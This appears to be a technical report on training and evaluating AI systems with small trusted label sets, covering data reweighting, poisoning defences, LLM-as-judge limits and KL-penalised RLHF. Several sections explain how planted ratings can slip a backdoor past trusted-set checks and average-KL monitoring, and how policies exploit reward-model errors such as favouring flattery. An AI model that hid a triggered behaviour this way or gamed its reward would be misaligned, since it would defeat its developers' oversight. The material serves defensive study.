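| 10% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 24% | 68% |
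| 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Guessing at random among ten classes would give an error of 90%. At a share of 60%, a company that tested its system only under normal conditions would see the error rise by three points and might think its trusted set good enough, but the system would collapse under a deliberate attack. A lopsided trusted set can thus stop giving most of its protection before it noticeably raises the error under normal conditions.

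### Preference data for language models

The experiments from 2018 to 2020 used small classifiers, mostly for images. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward models, using 155,577 human choices between chatbot answers from Arena, the site that Zhao and colleagues had studied. The trusted set was 6,796 pairs of answers to mathematics, science and programming questions, labelled by qualified annotators or automatic checks.

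Ren and colleagues' rule accounts for the effect of the weights over only one training step. Driss and colleagues instead train the reward model for many steps, measure its loss on the trusted pairs and calculate how a small change in each weight would have altered that loss. They adjust the weights accordingly and continue, usually through several complete training runs. When they looked only one step ahead, the results were significantly worse, which they think may explain why weighting failed in some earlier work.

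On new pairs from the same specialist source, weighting reduced the loss from 0.663 to 0.557. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the preferred answer, so a coin flip would score 0.693. The typical probability rose from about 51.5% to 57.3%, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing on these questions and the weighted one was still far from reliable.

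Discarding data worked less well than weighting it. Driss and colleagues compared their weighting method with three methods that estimate each pair's usefulness and keep only the most useful pairs. The best of the three reached a loss of 0.619, against 0.578 for weighting. When the selection methods kept only a small share of the pairs, those pairs leaned towards longer answers, and the reward model could learn to use length as a shortcut. Filtering can therefore strengthen a bias already present in the data.

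Weighting also helped with bad sources. Driss and colleagues mixed in examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers. These examples could harm ordinary training, especially when they made up a large share of the data, and weighting repaired the harm in almost all cases. In another test, they combined 45,000 human choices with 110,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Training on the weighted mixture beat training on either source alone, while the unweighted mixture was no better than the human choices alone.

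For a company with few trusted pairs, the most useful experiment is on how to divide them. Driss and colleagues started with 33,000 ordinary pairs and varied the number of specialist pairs from about 1,700 to 6,796. At every number tested, the best division was to reserve 250 for setting the weights and add the rest to the training data. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that a small trusted set is enough to set the weights. We can't tell from Driss and colleagues' experiment what to do with only 100 pairs, and they used another 100 just to decide when to stop training.

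The calculation takes a lot of computation, but a company may not have to repeat it for every model. Driss and colleagues also learned a simple rule that computes a pair's weight from a numerical summary of its text. The rule has 4,609 adjustable numbers, regardless of the number of pairs. It did about as well as learning a separate weight for each pair, and it still helped when they applied it to new pairs and to reward models up to 14 times as large.

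Weighting data with the help of trusted labels doesn't always work better than weighting it without them. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. They flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random and learned weights for the training pairs in two ways. One method used a small set of trusted pairs. The other, which used none, translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and favoured weights under which the model preferred the same answer for both wordings.

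With 20% of the labels flipped, the version with trusted pairs beat standard DPO in 52.8% of comparisons on summaries and 58.9% on dialogue. The version without them did so in 61.6% and 65.1%. At the higher noise levels the two were within two points of each other, too close to tell apart with 800 test prompts. Qu and colleagues point out that a small set can be unrepresentative even if its labels are correct. Their test also flipped labels at random, and trusted examples had helped least against that kind of corruption in the image experiments. Checking for consistency would help less against a shared bias, because a model that has learned to rank flattering answers higher will probably do so however the question is worded.

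Even when labels were flipped at random, high noise made the bad pairs hard to find. For summaries with 20% of labels flipped, the method without trusted pairs gave correct pairs an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. For dialogue with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the method barely distinguished between them.

A company can also discard all of a user's data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) inferred how attentive users were from their choices between answers by two models, again without trusted labels. Removing the data of seemingly careless users raised the trained model's win rate over a baseline from 60% to 64%, and perfect knowledge of who was careless would have raised it to 67%. The threshold for removal has to be strict enough to exclude careless users but lenient enough to leave sufficient data. When both answers came from the same model, careless users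 were so hard to identify that filtering made no difference, although perfect knowledge of who was careless would still have brought the rate to 67%.

### What gets past a trusted set

Ren and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, their method never increases the loss on the trusted examples, but the proof covers no other examples. Suppose one parameter of the company's assistant controls the general quality of its answers and another controls whether it recommends the attacker's product after a certain phrase. None of the 100 checked prompts contains the phrase, so the trusted gradient is (1, 0). An honest rating has the same gradient. The attacker plants ratings that praise good answers that also recommend the product, and each planted rating has the gradient (0.8, 0.6). The dot products of the honest and planted gradients with the trusted gradient are 1 and 0.8, so a planted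 rating gets 80% of the weight of an honest one.

FLTrust has the same weakness. If 80 contributors send (1, 0) and 20 send (0.8, 0.6), the trust scores are 1 and 0.8 and add up to 96. The weighted average in the second direction is 20 × 0.8 × 0.6 / 96, or 0.1, so each round moves the model a tenth of a step towards the backdoor, and no trusted example corrects this. Gold Loss Correction also misses the attack, because it estimates its matrix from predictions on prompts without the phrase.

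In Cao and colleagues' tests, FLTrust held backdoors to a success rate of at most 3% when the trusted set was unbiased. But those attackers gave their planted examples wrong labels, which probably set their updates at odds with the trusted one. They also multiplied their updates by the number of contributors, which FLTrust's rescaling undid. The attack designed around the trust score aimed to raise the overall error, not to plant a backdoor. A patient attacker whose updates stay close to the trusted direction would be a harder test.

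Blatant corruption is much easier to filter. Driss and colleagues analyse a simplified problem, linear regression in which about half of the examples have wrong labels. The learner tries every subset of a fixed size and keeps the one that does best on the trusted set. As the label errors grow without limit, the chance that the chosen subset contains any bad example falls to at most exp(−n(½ − s)²), where n is the number of untrusted examples and s is the share of them that the learner keeps. With n = 1,000 and s = 0.4, that is less than one in 20,000. Two trusted examples are enough for this result, because a single enormous error in the subset ruins the fit on them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will keep the errors small or place them where the trusted set has no examples.

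### When the trusted set is contaminated

All of these methods assume that the trusted set is correct. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) measured what happens when it contains bad examples. With 100 clean trusted images, one detector caught 99.95% of poisoned images, but it caught only 3.11% after one of the 100 was replaced with a poisoned image. A weighting method related to Ren and colleagues' was less affected. With 20 mislabelled images among the 100, its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 81.8%, still above the 70.0% from training without any defence. Random mistakes in the trusted set make the weighting less effective, whereas a single planted example can cause a detector to accept poisoned data.

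Having people check the examples doesn't remove the danger. Zeng and colleagues hired 48 experts from three labelling companies to inspect sets of 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The experts missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the label, about 11% when both the image and the label had been changed, and more than 86%, hardly better than chance, when only the image had been changed. Suppose the company draws 100 examples from a pool like this, about ten of them poisoned, and its experts remove everything they find suspicious. About one poisoned example would remain if the attacker had changed both image and label, and nearly nine if only the image, while one was enough to disable the detector.

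Automatic tools for finding clean examples were often no better. For one attack that changed labels, picking images at random from the affected class gave a set that was 83% clean, while a tool that looked for unusual losses early in training gave one that was 69% clean. Zeng and colleagues therefore built their own tool, Meta-Sift, which needs no trusted examples to start with. It relies on the expectation that a model trained on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. Ideally, it would search for the part B of the dataset D that makes the loss on the remainder as large as possible:

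$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{z\in D\setminus B} L\big(\theta^*(B),z\big),\qquad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{z\in B}L(\theta,z)$$

B must contain at least half of the data. Trying every division is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and uses a small network to set the weights from the examples' losses. It starts with all weights at 1, trains briefly and stops before many examples have been removed from B. It repeats this with different random seeds, averages the weights and picks the examples with the highest averages in each class. It doesn't have to find all the clean data, since a few hundred clean examples are enough for most defences.

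Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift on four image datasets under twelve attack settings. Under a wide range of attacks, every example it picked was clean. Existing defences, including tools that repair a model after training, worked about as well with these examples as with randomly chosen clean ones, and sometimes better.

Meta-Sift has to assume that clean examples are the majority. A model trained on either the clean or the poisoned part would do badly on the other, so only the requirement that B hold at least half of the data determines which part is kept. The company faced the same symmetry with its two equally convincing clusters of scores, and here too a few examples from outside the pool would be needed to break it. Meta-Sift also requires data that divides into parts that predict each other badly. If most users prefer flattery, that preference runs through all the ratings, and a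 model trained on one half will predict the other half well.

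## How many untrusted labels a trusted one is worth

Ratings that share a bias, such as a preference for flattery, can still be worth using. How much they add depends on the size of the bias, and we can calculate this amount exactly for the simplest task, estimating an average.

Suppose the company wants to know the average quality of its assistant's answers, on a scale where individual scores have a standard deviation σ of 1. Experts score k = 100 randomly chosen answers and users score n = 100,000 others, but the users' scores are too high by b on average. The mean squared error of an estimate is the expected square of its distance from the truth. It is σ²/k for the experts' average and b² + σ²/n for the users' average. Collecting more user ratings shrinks only the σ²/n term.

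Now give the users' average a weight w and the experts' average a weight 1 − w. The two averages err independently, so the combined error is

$$\mathrm{MSE}(w)=(1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+w^2\left(b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the error at that weight:

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma^2/k}{\sigma^2/k+b^2+\sigma^2/n},\qquad \frac{\sigma^2}{\mathrm{MSE}(w^*)}=k+\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2+\sigma^2/n}$$

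For an average of m trusted scores, σ²/MSE is m, so the last term is the number of trusted scores the whole untrusted set is worth. The experts' scores alone have an error of 0.010, and the table shows what the ratings add.

| Bias b | Best weight on users | Error at best weight | Error if every score counts equally | Worth of the 100,000 ratings in trusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
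| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 | 398 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0096 | 0.25 | 4 |

Even with a small bias, most of the ratings add little. At b = 0.05, the first 400 ratings are worth 200 trusted scores, 10,000 are worth 385 and all 100,000 are worth 398. However many ratings the company collects, they can't be worth more than σ²/b² trusted scores, which is 400 here.

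Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, derive the same formula and use it to explain why adding a large second dataset to a small one can backfire. At b = 0.5, for example, giving every score equal weight makes the error 25 times that of the experts alone. They also extend the formula from averages to trained models. Let E_t(k) be the excess test error after training on k trusted examples alone, E_u(n) the excess after training on n untrusted ones alone, and E_u(∞) what would remain with unlimited untrusted data. Training on both, with weight w on the untrusted set, then gives an excess error of approximately

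$$w^2E_u(\infty)+\Big[w^2\big(E_u(n)-E_u(\infty)\big)^{1/\beta}+(1-w)^2E_t(k)^{1/\beta}\Big]^{\beta}$$

where β is an exponent fitted to the data. With β = 1 this is the formula for the average. A developer can train on each source separately, measure how the error falls with size, and predict the best weight and the benefit of buying more untrusted data. In a test on film reviews, with IMDB as the target and Rotten Tomatoes as the second source, the weighted mixture did better than either source alone, while the unweighted one could get worse as the second source grew.

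### A bias too small to detect

The best weight depends on the bias b, which the company doesn't know. The obvious estimate of b is the users' average minus the experts' average. Its variance is σ²/k + σ²/n, so its standard error is 0.1. A bias of 0.05 is half a standard error, so the company couldn't distinguish it from zero.

To detect a bias of 0.05 four times out of five with a standard 5% significance test, the company would need about 3,200 checked answers. The ratings would still be worth only 398 trusted scores, an eighth of what the company had already collected. This is because the bias is at least as hard to estimate as the quantity itself when the two estimates are independent, as Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) state in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*.

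A wrong guess about the bias can lead to a large error. If the company assumes a bias of 0.05, it gives the users a weight of 0.8. If the bias is really 0.2, the error is 0.026, which is 2.6 times the error from using the experts' scores alone. A bias of 0.2 also has about an even chance of going undetected by the significance test.

The company could instead plug the measured difference into the formula for w*, so that a large disagreement lowers the users' weight. Oberst and colleagues prove that the resulting error is never more than a fixed multiple of the trusted estimate's error. But when estimating a single quantity, no method can beat the trusted estimate at every possible bias. In one of their simulations, with two equally precise estimates, plugging in the difference stopped helping once the bias passed about two standard errors. Nearly all the methods they compared did the most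 damage when the bias was between three and five standard errors, which was large enough to hurt but still hard to detect.

If the company estimates three or more averages at once, say one for each topic, it can choose the weight from the data and still lower the total expected error, however large the biases are. This result is called Stein's paradox. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for medical questions may get worse while the others improve.

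Getting a better estimate is also easier than knowing that it is better. Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, study medical trials supplemented by large patient databases. If the database is much larger than the trial, pooling helps only when the bias is below the trial's standard error, σ/√k. They construct an estimate that adapts to an unknown bias and comes within logarithmic factors of the best achievable error. Confidence intervals can't adapt in this way. An interval that must remain valid for biases up to σ/√k must have a length of that order even if the bias is zero. The company might therefore have an estimate as good as one from 500 checked answers but be unable to validly claim more precision than 100 checked answers support.

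### Correcting an average with paired labels

The company can measure the bias more precisely if users have also rated the answers that the experts checked. The difference between the two verdicts on the same answer doesn't include the variation in quality from answer to answer, which made the previous comparison so noisy. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements, uses such pairs. It averages the cheap labels, then adds the mean error that the trusted set reveals. Let $f_i$ be the cheap labels on n unchecked answers, and let $f_j$ and $Y_j$ be the cheap and correct labels on the k checked ones:

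$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}(Y_j-f_j)$$

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{k}$$

Suppose users gave a thumbs-up to 75% of the unchecked answers but to only 70 of the 100 checked ones, and the experts approved 67 of those 100. On the checked answers, the users' approval rate was 3 percentage points above the experts', so the estimate is 75% − 3%, or 72%. It also equals 67% + 5%. Users' approval rate was 5 points lower on the checked answers than on the rest, which suggests that the experts happened to draw a slightly poor batch, and adding 5% adjusts for that.

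The untrusted labels don't bias the estimate, however inaccurate they are. Their expected value is the same on checked and unchecked answers, so it cancels and leaves the expected value of Y. If users rated at random, the estimate would be noisy but still correct on average, and the confidence interval would widen to reflect the noise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such intervals are valid regardless of the quality of the untrusted labels, and extend the method to medians and regression coefficients. The basic method requires that the checked and unchecked answers be random samples from the same population, and that the source of the untrusted labels has not learned from the checked answers.

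The estimate can be valid and still be less precise than the experts' average. In the earlier corruption matrix, users approve 90% of good answers and 40% of bad ones. If 70% of the assistant's answers are good, Var(Y) is 0.21 and Var(Y − f) is 0.1875, so 100 checked answers combined with the ratings give the same precision as about 112 checked answers alone. If the assistant improves until 90% of its answers are good, Var(Y) falls to 0.09 but Var(Y − f) falls only to 0.1275. The 100 checked answers with the ratings then give the same precision as about 71 alone, so the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the ratings.

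A refinement avoids this loss by taking a weighted average of $\hat\theta$ and the plain average of the experts' verdicts. The best weight on $\hat\theta$ is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+k/n)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

and with this weight the ratings never increase the variance. In the example with 70% good answers, λ* is 0.56 and the 100 checked answers do the work of 139. With 90% good answers, λ* is 0.35 and they do the work of 121.

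### The factor-of-two limit

Those modest gains are typical. Developers often use one language model as a judge of another, with its verdicts standing in for an expert's, and hope that a few expert labels will be enough to correct it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much this can save when both the correct verdict and the judge's verdict are yes or no. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. No unbiased method that has k randomly chosen answers with both verdicts, and any number with only the judge's, can do better than

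$$k_{\text{effective}}=\frac{k}{1-\rho^2}$$

The tuned version of prediction-powered inference is the best such method. Let p be the share of the evaluated model's answers that are actually good, and A the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct. Dorner and colleagues show that if

$$0.5\le A\le p$$

then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge's verdicts can at most double the effective number of expert labels. Under this condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, and the model's few failures are hard to pick out among the judge's errors.

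The company's users meet the condition once 90% of the answers are good. They then agree with the experts on 87% of answers, up from 81% when 70% were good, but their ratings are worth less. A high agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how many expert labels the company can save. Dorner and colleagues prove that for any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%, there are cases where the judge's verdicts save no expert labels.

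The limit loosens when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the evaluated model's mistakes, the bound becomes 2/ε, so a tenfold reduction in expert labels requires a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. The theorem assumes that the experts' sample is uniformly random. Sampling separately within groups of questions can help, but in tests with strong models it rarely more than doubled the value of the expert labels. The theorem also covers only unbiased methods, so it doesn't rule out the fivefold gain at b = 0.05 in the first table, which assumed that the company already knew how large the bias was.

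Dorner and colleagues computed the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers. When the judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when the leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. The saving rose a little when the judge could give probabilities, reaching slightly above two for a model about five percentage points less accurate than its judge.

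Using the judge's verdicts without correction is even riskier. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the best model gets the lowest score.

### Spending a labelling budget

The limit applies to measuring a model, and training one can be different. A language model has already learned a great deal from text, and labels may only have to specify which question it should answer. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between correct and weak labels. They priced a correct label at $1 and a weak one, produced by the small model Qwen-1.5 0.5B, at $0.10. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, on weak labels and then on correct ones, using yes-or-no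 versions of standard language tasks. The table gives the best accuracy they reached at each budget, averaged over three tasks. The last column is calculated from the prices.

| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak share of labels | Weak share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | all | all |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 87% | none | none |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three regimes. With very little money, the company can't buy enough labels of either kind to finish training, and the model learns more from ten weak labels than from one correct one. With a medium budget, it can buy enough weak labels that more would add little, and the rest of the money is best spent on correct labels. With a large budget, it can afford enough correct labels to finish training and doesn't need weak ones. The accuracies varied by one or two points between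 runs, so the best shares are approximate.

The prices are hypothetical. They also exclude the 8,000 correct labels that Mallen and Belrose used to train the small model before it produced the weak labels. Those 8,000 labels would have cost more than any budget in the table. Excluding them is reasonable if the small model represents a cheap human labeller, but a company that had to build its own weak labeller would need to count their cost.

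The training method also affects how many untrusted labels a trusted one is worth. At $65, putting two worked examples before each question raised accuracy from 70% to 75%, and it hardly mattered whether the labels on those examples were correct. At $257, using the trusted labels on the questions the weakly trained model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79%. Choosing questions this way means experts can't label them until the first stage of training is over.

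Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but 256 brought out most of the knowledge in Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted, so Mallen and Belrose found no budget at which weak labels would have helped it. They consider the evidence for this trend weak, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini to follow instructions and OpenAI's service may have differed in other ways. If the trend holds, 100 trusted labels are worth more to a company with a stronger model, provided that the model already has the knowledge it needs.

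### Other tasks and prices

Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, measured more directly how much a trusted example is worth. They replaced human-written training examples for fact-checking and question-answering with ones written by GPT-3.5. Replacing up to 90% of the human examples usually lowered accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it a lot. In a set of 5,000 examples, including 125 human ones was reliably better than including none.

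They then fitted a curve to the performance of models trained only on synthetic examples, and used it to calculate how many more synthetic examples would match the improvement from adding 200 human ones. On WANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the median was 16,905, or about 85 synthetic examples for each human one. The ratios were about 30 and 185 on two question-answering datasets, but close to one on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset where performance had already levelled off. The curve is logarithmic, so the larger figures come from extending a nearly flat line and are very uncertain.

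In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), 1,497 human labels beat the same number of labels from a language model by 2.9 to 3.3 points on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Using 7.6 times as many model labels still left a gap of 1.1 to 2.3 points. The model labels cost less than 70 cents in total, so a gap of that size is easy to accept for many purposes.

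*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) sorted news in African languages by topic and added labelled news from other languages to a small set in the target language. The extra data made the first 25 to 100 target labels worth several times as many, but lowered accuracy once there were more than a few hundred target labels. We would expect this from the calculation for averages, because the experiment weighted both kinds of data equally. With equal weights and a large biased set, pooling starts to hurt when k exceeds roughly σ²/b².

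Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) found no mixed regime in *Human or Synthetic?*, where they trained three models of seven to eight billion parameters on pairs of answers. They estimated that a human-labelled pair costs $1.30, about 130 times as much as one that language models write and judge. For helpfulness, synthetic pairs brought most of their benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. With budgets of up to $1,000, enough for 769 human pairs, the best human dataset barely improved on the untrained models. At $13,000, the best human dataset overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data.

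Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources, with 95% to 99% going to human data. A mixture's average result almost never beat that of the better source alone. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarization, mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons with reference summaries, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. These results may differ from Mallen and Belrose's because Mallen and Belrose finished training on the correct labels, while Banerjee and colleagues mixed both kinds of data in a single run. Another possible reason is that the human pairs were not a trusted set in the sense used here. They came from several public datasets of uneven quality, and a language model decided which answers won.

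Training on a small amount of human data alone could also make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of summarization comparisons before training and only 20% after training on 230 human pairs. It took about 6,000 pairs to recover. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a little training can damage a skill the model already has before there is enough data to improve it. That possibility is a reason for the company not to train on its 100 checked answers alone.

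### When the labels come from an attacker

The weak labels in these experiments were wrong because their sources were careless, limited or trained on something else. No one chose these mistakes for their effect, so the exchange rates don't apply to labels from an adversary. An attacker who plants 100 of the 100,000 ratings changes the average rating by at most 0.1 percentage points and barely affects the correlation between users and experts. The company would therefore calculate nearly the same value for its ratings, even though a few well-chosen votes can change what a model learns.

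Prediction-powered inference can handle deliberately false labels only if the labels on the checked answers are representative of the rest. Suppose attackers can tell which answers the experts will check, leave the ratings on those unchanged, and raise the approval of all other answers from 75% to 85%. The basic estimate then rises by ten percentage points and the tuned one, with λ = 0.56, by 5.6, but the confidence interval does not account for this bias. The company can prevent this by choosing the answers to check at random after all the ratings are in. The checked answers then include false ratings in about the same proportion as the rest, and the correction removes their effect on average.

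## Staying close to a reference policy when the reward is wrong

Even if the company corrects its ratings as well as it can, its reward model will misjudge some answers, and reinforcement learning tends to find them. The usual safeguard is to penalize the policy for departing from a reference policy. Suppose for now that the company fully trusts its reference policy and would be content to release it unchanged. (A reference policy learned by imitation has errors of its own.)

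For a given prompt, let R(y) be the proxy reward of answer y, and let π_ref(y) and π(y) be the probabilities that the reference policy and the trained policy give to it. RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

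Taking logarithms gives R(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and leave

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π\*. The optimum is therefore π\*, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

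An answer that the reference policy almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is large compared with β. Suppose the reward model has an exploit, a strange text that it scores at 1 while ordinary answers score 0, and the reference policy produces this text once in a million answers. The optimal policy then uses the exploit in 0.015% of answers when β = 0.2, 2.2% when β = 0.1, and 99.8% when β = 0.05. The protection disappears within a narrow range of β around 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.07.

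A KL penalty protects against errors in outputs the reference policy rarely produces, but it does much less against a fault that is already common. If the reference policy flatters the user in 10% of answers and the reward model scores flattery at 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 flatters the user in 94% of answers. The same setting kept the exploit at 0.015%.

A backdoor can also escape notice if the company monitors only the average KL divergence. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains the attacker's phrase, and on those prompts the policy always makes a recommendation that has a reference probability of one in a million. The KL divergence on each of those prompts is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, but this adds only 0.0014 nats to the average over all prompts.

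### When errors in the reward can be enormous

Now let the exploit score 1,000 instead of 1. A policy that uses it in 1% of answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a divergence of

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.000001}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.999999}\approx 0.08\text{ nats}$$

The policy's mean reward rises by 10, which outweighs the KL penalty for any β below about 120. Even if the policy used the exploit every time, its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only 13.8 nats.

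More extreme exploits can require even less divergence from the reference policy. In the table, an exploit's probability under the reference policy is inversely proportional to the square of its score, and the learned policy uses each exploit just often enough to raise the mean reward by 10.

| Exploit's score | Reference probability | Share of answers using it | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
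| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001% | 0.0000002 |

If the reward has a heavy tail, the divergence from the reference policy shrinks towards zero as the exploit becomes more extreme, while the gain in proxy reward stays the same. A heavy tail means that the probability of a score above s falls more slowly than any exponential function of s. If the probability fell as e^(−s), raising the mean by 10 would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however extreme the exploit was.

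Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in general in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), any gain in its mean vanishes as the divergence does, so these policies end up no better than the reference policy. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimization fails to improve the true reward. The theorem does not limit the damage that a rarely used exploit might do.

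Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward are far less harmful. If the proxy reward is V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, the factor exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). If both factors have finite averages, the optimal policy favours answers with a high V exactly as much as it would without the error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that true reward then grows without limit as β shrinks, provided that V has no upper limit.

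The errors must be independent of true quality, not just average zero at every level of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for answers more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for the rest it has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. If we keep only answers that score above a threshold, then as the threshold rises, their average quality falls back to that of the original answers, because the highest scores come from mediocre answers with large positive errors.

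They also tested how two public reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, distribute their scores. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), the small model's scores looked roughly normal, which means light-tailed. Starling's scores also looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B, but were ambiguous on random tokens.

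Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.6 points above the average for Llama's texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of answers would raise mean reward by about 0.026 and diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. The imagined exploit raised mean reward by 10 with a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

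These results make catastrophic Goodhart unlikely for the two models, but they don't rule it out. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A developer can prevent the problem by limiting the reward to a fixed range, although this creates a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

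Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimizing against small reward models eventually lowers true quality, which would not happen if the reward errors were light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, and that the features that inflate reward also make answers worse. If so, the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

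### A hard cap on every output

Under a KL penalty, a large enough reward can raise an output's probability by any amount. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), prevents this. It ranks the reference policy's possible outputs by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked outputs that together make up a fraction q of the reference probability, and picks one at random in proportion to the reference probabilities. With q = 0.1, a company could approximate this by generating many answers from the reference policy and choosing one at random from the best-scoring tenth.

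No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any measure of harm c(y) that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)]=\sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,c(y)$$

where π_q is the quantilizer's policy. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes at most ten times the reference policy's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times, even if nobody has specified what the harm is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. With q = 0.1, the exploit can rise from one answer in a million to at most one in 100,000, whether it scores 1 or a billion. Choosing the highest-scoring of n reference answers has a similar cap, since no answer can become more than n times as likely.

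The cap protects against harm but doesn't ensure improvement. Kwa and colleagues also studied keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of the true reward, and its tail is sufficiently heavy and much heavier than the true reward's, the average true reward of the selected outputs falls back to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better than the policy it started from.

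The guarantee is weaker when the reference policy already does more harm. If the reference policy gives dangerous advice in 0.1% of answers, a 0.01-quantilizer might do so in 10%. The caps also multiply over successive decisions. If a 0.1-quantilizer separately chooses each of an agent's ten steps, some sequence of steps could become 10^10 times as likely as under the reference policy. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many steps and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the task.

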